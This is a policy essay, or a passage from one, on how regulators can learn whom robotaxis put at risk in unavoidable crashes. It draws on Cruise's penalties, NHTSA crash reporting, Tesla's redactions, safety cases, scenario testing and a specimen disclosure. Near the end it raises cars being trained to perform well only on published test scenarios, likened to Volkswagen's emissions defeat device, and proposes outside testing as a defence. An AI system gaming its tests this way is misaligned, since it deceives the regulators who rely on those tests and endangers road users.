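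In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million, file regular reports on its operations and meet the agency every quarter, as described in Insurance Journal's *Cruise Gets More Oversight After California Robotaxi Dragging Incident* (2024). The order was to last two years, with an optional third, and required a plan for better crash reporting, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. Cruise's reports had left out other information besides the dragging. NHTSA's order records that Cruise had by then checked its earlier reports and added missing details about the software's role or performance to four of them.

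The criminal settlement added a $500,000 fine, a safety compliance programme and three years of annual reports to prosecutors. The two federal penalties came to $2 million, at most a quarter of what the woman reportedly received. Losing its permits cost Cruise far more, because it could no longer run its driverless service in California.

In December 2024, within a month of the criminal settlement, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing the time and money needed to expand the business and growing competition. The firm under these obligations was now leaving the robotaxi business. NHTSA's Santa Monica investigation also covers what Waymo's car did after the impact, but the orders against Cruise bound only Cruise and don't establish whether another company's car may move after hitting someone.

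## How regulators and the public can see the choice

Seven years before the Cruise crash, the US government briefly asked firms to explain how their cars resolve conflicts between one person's safety and another's. NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, published in September 2016, listed ethics among the fifteen topics for firms to cover in a letter to the agency. The letters were voluntary, but NHTSA planned to make them compulsory.

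NHTSA wrote that a car's programming, whether hand-coded or produced by machine learning, "may establish an implicit or inherent decision rule" even if nobody intends an ethical rule. One example was a crash where a car can protect the people in one vehicle only by making those in another less safe. NHTSA wanted companies to decide such cases deliberately and openly, with input from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users.

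In 2014 Claims Journal reported Patrick Lin's view that carmakers had a duty to show they had thought hard about what their cars should do in unavoidable crashes, and to publish their answers. Bernard Soriano, who handled driverless cars at California's Department of Motor Vehicles, also said, "There will have to be some sort of explanation."

In September 2017, under a new administration, NHTSA replaced the policy with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, which is also voluntary. A federal filing on OMB.report records that the agency dropped ethics, along with privacy and vehicle registration. The US Department of Transportation said only that it had revised "unnecessary design elements". In *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the change, arguing that nobody agrees on the right ethical framework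 for these cars. This lack of agreement is a good reason for a government not to impose an answer, but it also makes firms' own answers worth asking for.

### What American crash reports contain

Since 2021 NHTSA has required firms to report crashes, under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, sets out the current duties and how many crashes the agency expects firms to report:

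| | Automated driving system | Driver assistance that a person supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Report within five days | Death, hospital treatment, an airbag going off, a vulnerable road user hit, or a vehicle towed away | The same, except towing |
| Report the following month | Other crashes with property damage, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the car hit something, or no other vehicle was involved | Nothing |
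| Expected crashes a year | 5,425 | 3,704 |

A firm whose car hit the cyclist would therefore have to report the crash within five days of learning about it. NHTSA publishes the reports monthly, but a firm can ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. The agency keeps these items secret until its chief counsel rules on the request.

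Even a complete report would reveal little about the choice, because it has to describe what the car did but not what else the car could have done or why it didn't. The order also covers only crashes. With the running example's invented odds, a car that always swerves endangers the oncoming driver in every one of 100 emergencies, but it hits nobody in 20 of them, and those 20 produce no report. In 2016 NHTSA saw value in records of near misses with pedestrians and cyclists, but in May 2026 it declined to require them because of the extra work for firms.

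NHTSA's officials see the items withheld from the public and can demand more, including the data behind a crash. But they have to think to ask, and the company writes the first account, as Cruise did. NHTSA rejected suggestions that someone independent should verify the reports, arguing that this would delay them and that the agency investigates further where necessary.

Reports also depend on the firm finding out about a crash. Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that Ford had learned of one fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system from a social media post two weeks later, and of another from federal investigators after a month. It wanted NHTSA to require any firm that can monitor its cars to find such crashes. NHTSA kept its existing definition, which covers information from any source but doesn't require a firm to look for it. In Consumer Reports' survey of 2,228 American adults,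 89% said self-driving car companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents to regulators.

### What Tesla withholds and Waymo doesn't

Waymo gives a detailed account of each crash. Tesla withheld every account of its robotaxis' crashes for about a year and was the only operator of automated driving systems to do so, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. Tesla released all 17 accounts in May 2026, and they are a useful test of how much the public can learn from a written account.

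In seven of the 17, another road user ran into a Tesla that was stopped or creeping forward. In eight, the Tesla touched something that wasn't moving, such as a fence, a kerb or a parked tow truck. A remote operator was driving in two of those eight, which Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* treated as the main news. In the remaining two of the 17, the Tesla had to respond to something moving into its path. In one, a car reversed towards it in a car park. In the other, a dog ran out from the right at a junction while the Tesla was doing 27 mph (43 km/h) in the centre lane. The Tesla slowed and steered left, but the dog hit the bumper and later ran off.

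Of these cases, the one with the dog is most like the cyclist case. The account doesn't mention whether anyone was in the lane to the left, or whether the car would still have steered left if someone had been there. The release showed who was to blame for most of the crashes, but not whom the car protects.

Tesla's newer robotaxi crash accounts are still readable. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from September 2026, which describes a car with two riders hitting a pothole in Dallas. However, Lambert (2026) calculated in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla withholds 99.9% of the accounts for the driver-assistance system in its customers' cars. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost nothing. Tesla files about 85% of all driver-assistance crash reports, partly because its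 customers use the system so much.

Lambert has been matching the redacted reports to local news by place, time and vehicle. In October he described a crash in which a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man (Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). The public file shows that Autopilot/FSD was engaged, but Tesla's account of what happened is redacted. Consumer Reports argues that details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential". That seems right for Tesla's account, since police reports contain the same sort of information.

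### What Washington is working on

NHTSA plans to turn its crash-reporting order into a permanent regulation. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the agency is also working on requirements for how self-driving cars behave on the road, in response to a series of mishaps. The agency intends to ask the public how to assess these cars, and it wants objective, repeatable tests. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill from early 2026, proposed that each developer prepare a safety case. None of these plans is known to include a question about how a car divides risk between people. A repeatable test of emergency behaviour would be a natural place to add one.

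### Permits and approvals in California, Britain and Europe

Other governments examine a car before it goes into service, so their officials see more than NHTSA does at that stage:

| | What officials see | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| California | Permit applications and collision reports | Collision reports from firms that are testing cars |
| Britain, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Safety information from the firm seeking authorisation, and evidence that inspectors gather after incidents | The government's safety principles, and its reports on how the cars perform |
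| EU | The manufacturer's safety documents, audits, test results and reports of serious incidents | Mainly the fact that a vehicle has approval |

California's collision reports have the same limits as the federal ones. Since 2025 the state has been moving towards requiring a safety case with permit applications, which would give its officials much more to read. But the state is not known to ask for the explanation that Soriano expected in 2014.

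The British Act requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads safer overall. A fleet could meet both aims while moving risk from people in cars to cyclists, as in the invented city where cars always steered towards the smaller group. Ministers could address this by adding a principle about who bears the risk. The Act also makes it a crime for a firm to give false safety information or withhold it, so Cruise would have faced greater legal risk in Britain for leaving something out. The government has aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

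The British scheme grew out of work by the Law Commission, which proposed two routes to authorisation, one of them through international approval, according to *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety*. International approval follows United Nations regulations, which the EU and Britain both use. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane, and its guidance includes a model of a competent driver. This driver takes 0.4 s to recognise a risk and another 0.75 s to start braking. At 13 m/s, the car travels 15 m in that time, so it would reach the cyclist, 12 m ahead, before the model driver started braking. The regulation doesn't apply to streets with cyclists, so this is only an illustration. A benchmark like this identifies crashes that a car should have prevented, but it gives no guidance on who should bear the risk in other crashes.

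European officials could find out more than the public, because manufacturers must let them inspect confidential material. EU rules also limit what a car may do in an unavoidable crash, which gives officials a reason to ask. The public can't check what officials are told. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that the Dutch vehicle authority kept the file confidential when it assessed Tesla's driver-assistance system for use in Europe.

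### Safety cases and ethics standards

A firm could explain the choice in a safety case, which starts with a claim such as "the car does not create unreasonable risk for cyclists who enter its lane". The firm breaks this into smaller claims: the car detects the cyclist within 0.3 s, brakes at 8 m/s² on a dry road, and doesn't enter an occupied lane. It then supports each one with evidence from tests, simulation or driving records. Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 that lists what a safety case should address and calls for an independent assessment. Under the standard, the firm still decides how much risk is acceptable.

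What a firm has to prove therefore depends on its top claim. If it claims only that its cars cause fewer serious injuries than human drivers, it can prove this without saying who is injured. A car that endangered an oncoming driver by swerving would still support the claim if it injured fewer people than a human driver would have. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk* argues for considering legal and ethical issues as well as technical ones. A firm could do this by also claiming that no group of road users faces a higher risk from its cars than from an attentive human driver.

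ISO 39003, an international standard from 2023, covers the ethics of self-driving cars. It gives firms guidance on what to consider when they design a car's decision-making, but doesn't prescribe what the car should decide. A firm that follows it has presumably considered the risk to people such as cyclists, but outsiders still can't predict from this whether the car will swerve.

The firm could also just publish its policy. For a planner with written rules, this can be very informative. In the report's first example, braking had an expected harm of 18, and swerving had 0.6 × s + 10, where s is the severity of a head-on crash. The car swerves if:

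0.6 × s + 10 < 18, so s < 13.3

Anyone with the formula, the severity scores and the probabilities can work out exactly where the car's behaviour changes. A trained network has no such formula. Its maker can publish what the network is meant to do, as Nuro did for its delivery vehicle, but finding out whether the network does it requires testing.

Reed and colleagues want governments to write down the values a car should follow, and they report that developers would like clear guidance. A written goal would help people judge a network's behaviour, but someone would still have to measure that behaviour.

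### Testing the behaviour

A standard scenario test is the same for every car, whatever software it runs. An examiner simulates the cyclist's case many times, varying the distance, the speeds, the grip of the road, and the position of the oncoming car. The software drives each variation, and the examiner records whom the car hits and how hard.

The number of runs matters, especially for a network. Suppose the car swerves into an oncoming driver with probability p. The chance of seeing no such swerve in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a rough upper limit on p:

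(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If the car never swerves in 1,000 runs, its true swerve rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. After 10,000 runs without a swerve, that upper limit falls to about 0.03%. A few dozen demonstrations on a test track can't show that a swerve is rare.

An examiner can learn what the car's choice depends on by replaying a crash in simulation with details changed. The examiner first rebuilds a real crash from its recording, runs the software version that was driving, and checks that it does what the car did. The examiner then changes one fact at a time, for instance by removing the oncoming car, turning it into a bus, or replacing the cyclist with a pedestrian.

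Firms already have most of the tools they need to test what their cars do in unavoidable crashes. Reed and colleagues mention that Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes and replaced the driver whose manoeuvre had caused the collision with its own software. None of the crashes happened in these reconstructions. Waymo was testing whether its car would cause such crashes, but it could use the same reconstructions to examine who gets hurt when a crash can't be prevented.

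Examiners could also use this method to check whether a car complies with the German ban on weighting people by age. Suppose an examiner runs the cyclist's case 5,000 times with an adult and 5,000 times with a child of the same size and speed, and the car stays in its lane in 97.0% of the adult runs and 96.8% of the child runs. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 percentage points, so there is no sign of a preference. If the gap were five points, the firm would have to find the cause, which might be innocent, such as the software having more trouble recognising one of the figures.

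| Tool | Planner with written rules | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Predicts the choice, if the scores and probabilities are public too | States an intention |
| Safety case | Can trace the behaviour back to a rule | Has to rely on tests and on any separate safety checks |
| Scenario tests | Confirm that the software follows the rules | Are the main evidence of what the car does |
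| Altered replays | Find errors in perception and prediction | Show which facts affect the choice |
| Data and rewards | Matter mostly for the prediction stage | Help to explain a result but don't predict it |

Regulators should give little weight to the car's written explanations, because these are only loosely tied to how it drives. All the tests also depend on the simulator, so an examiner should run them both with and without the oncoming driver braking.

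### A specimen disclosure

A firm could fit the useful parts of all this on one page. For the running example, it might publish the page below, in which all the numbers are invented.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Software | Release 8, which replaces release 7 |
| Approach | Up to 47 km/h on this street, and no more than 40 km/h when a cyclist is waiting at the kerb |
| Intended behaviour | The car brakes as hard as the road allows and stays in its lane. It enters the oncoming lane only if it predicts that it will hit nobody there. It accepts a slow collision with a wall to avoid hitting a person. |
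| After a collision | The car stays where it stopped until a remote operator has checked for anyone underneath |
| Tests | 10,000 simulated variations, with the cyclist appearing 8 to 16 m ahead. An outside laboratory wrote half of them and did not show them to the firm beforehand. |
| Results | The car hit the cyclist in 6,860 variations. It entered the oncoming lane in 620 and had a head-on crash in 50. |
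| Training | Recorded human driving, including 4,000 emergencies that staff had judged good or bad, then simulation with a penalty of 100 for each expected serious injury, whoever suffers it |

A second table gives the expected number of serious injuries over the 10,000 variations:

| Person | Release 8 | Release 7 | Model of an attentive driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 1,900 (99.0%) | 2,050 (99.8%) | 3,600 (98.9%) |
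| Oncoming driver | 10 (0.5%) | 2 (0.1%) | 20 (0.5%) |
| Passenger | 10 (0.5%) | 2 (0.1%) | 20 (0.5%) |
| Total | 1,920 | 2,054 | 3,640 |

The two tables are much more useful together, because the stated policy alone doesn't reveal the crashes caused by wrong predictions. Under the policy, the car never knowingly drives at an oncoming vehicle. But in the tests, about one in twelve of its moves into the oncoming lane ended in a head-on crash because its predictions were wrong.

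The new release also prevents 150 serious injuries to cyclists but causes 16 more to people in cars. Someone who wants to minimise harm would approve. D'Amato and colleagues would object because the oncoming driver did nothing to create the danger, though that driver still faces less risk from the new release than from the attentive human. A regulator who saw these figures could ask the firm to justify the change before deploying it.

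### What firms might say against it

Tesla has argued that publishing its crash data would harm it financially because competitors could use the data to judge its progress. Electrek replied that secrecy hurt Tesla more, since most of the robotaxi crashes turned out not to be its car's fault. The specimen contains no code, and a competitor could learn little from it about how to build a better network. It is more reasonable to keep the size of each reward secret, and a firm could show the sizes to officials and publish only their effects.

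Firms could train their cars to do well only in the published scenarios. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. The specimen therefore has an outside laboratory test the car on variations that the laboratory creates. If the car enters the oncoming lane in 1% of the firm's variations but 9% of the laboratory's, it has been trained to the test. Training on the variations is acceptable if they are broad enough, because it then prepares the car for emergencies in general.

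The public may misread the figures. "Robotaxi puts 99% of the risk on cyclists" would be an easy headline to write, and the headlines about von Hugo's interview strayed far from what he said. In the specimen, the cyclist's share of the risk is almost the same with an attentive human driver, but the cyclist's actual risk is nearly twice as high as with the robotaxi. Shares should therefore always appear with the absolute numbers. Withholding the figures doesn't prevent misreading either. In June, Senator Markey's office (2026) complained to NHTSA of "serious statistical problems" in the safety figures Tesla publishes.

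Lawyers will probably worry most about the row on intended behaviour. In court, a cyclist's family could present it as proof that the firm had decided in advance to hit her. Reed and colleagues expect claimants in serious cases to demand a car's settings and algorithms anyway, so secrecy may only delay this. A legal duty to disclose would help, because no firm would then look worse than its rivals for disclosing. It might also push firms towards whatever is easiest to defend, which is usually braking in lane. But a firm that fears being sued by its own passenger might stop its cars from steering into a wall to avoid hitting a cyclist.

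The software changes every few weeks, so a disclosure about one release can't be relied on for the next. Simulations can keep up with these changes, unlike road tests, and a firm presumably already runs thousands of them before each release. It could update its disclosure page whenever any person's risk changes by more than a tenth. This would work only if people could tell which release was driving in a crash, but the software version is one of the three items that American firms may ask NHTSA to withhold.
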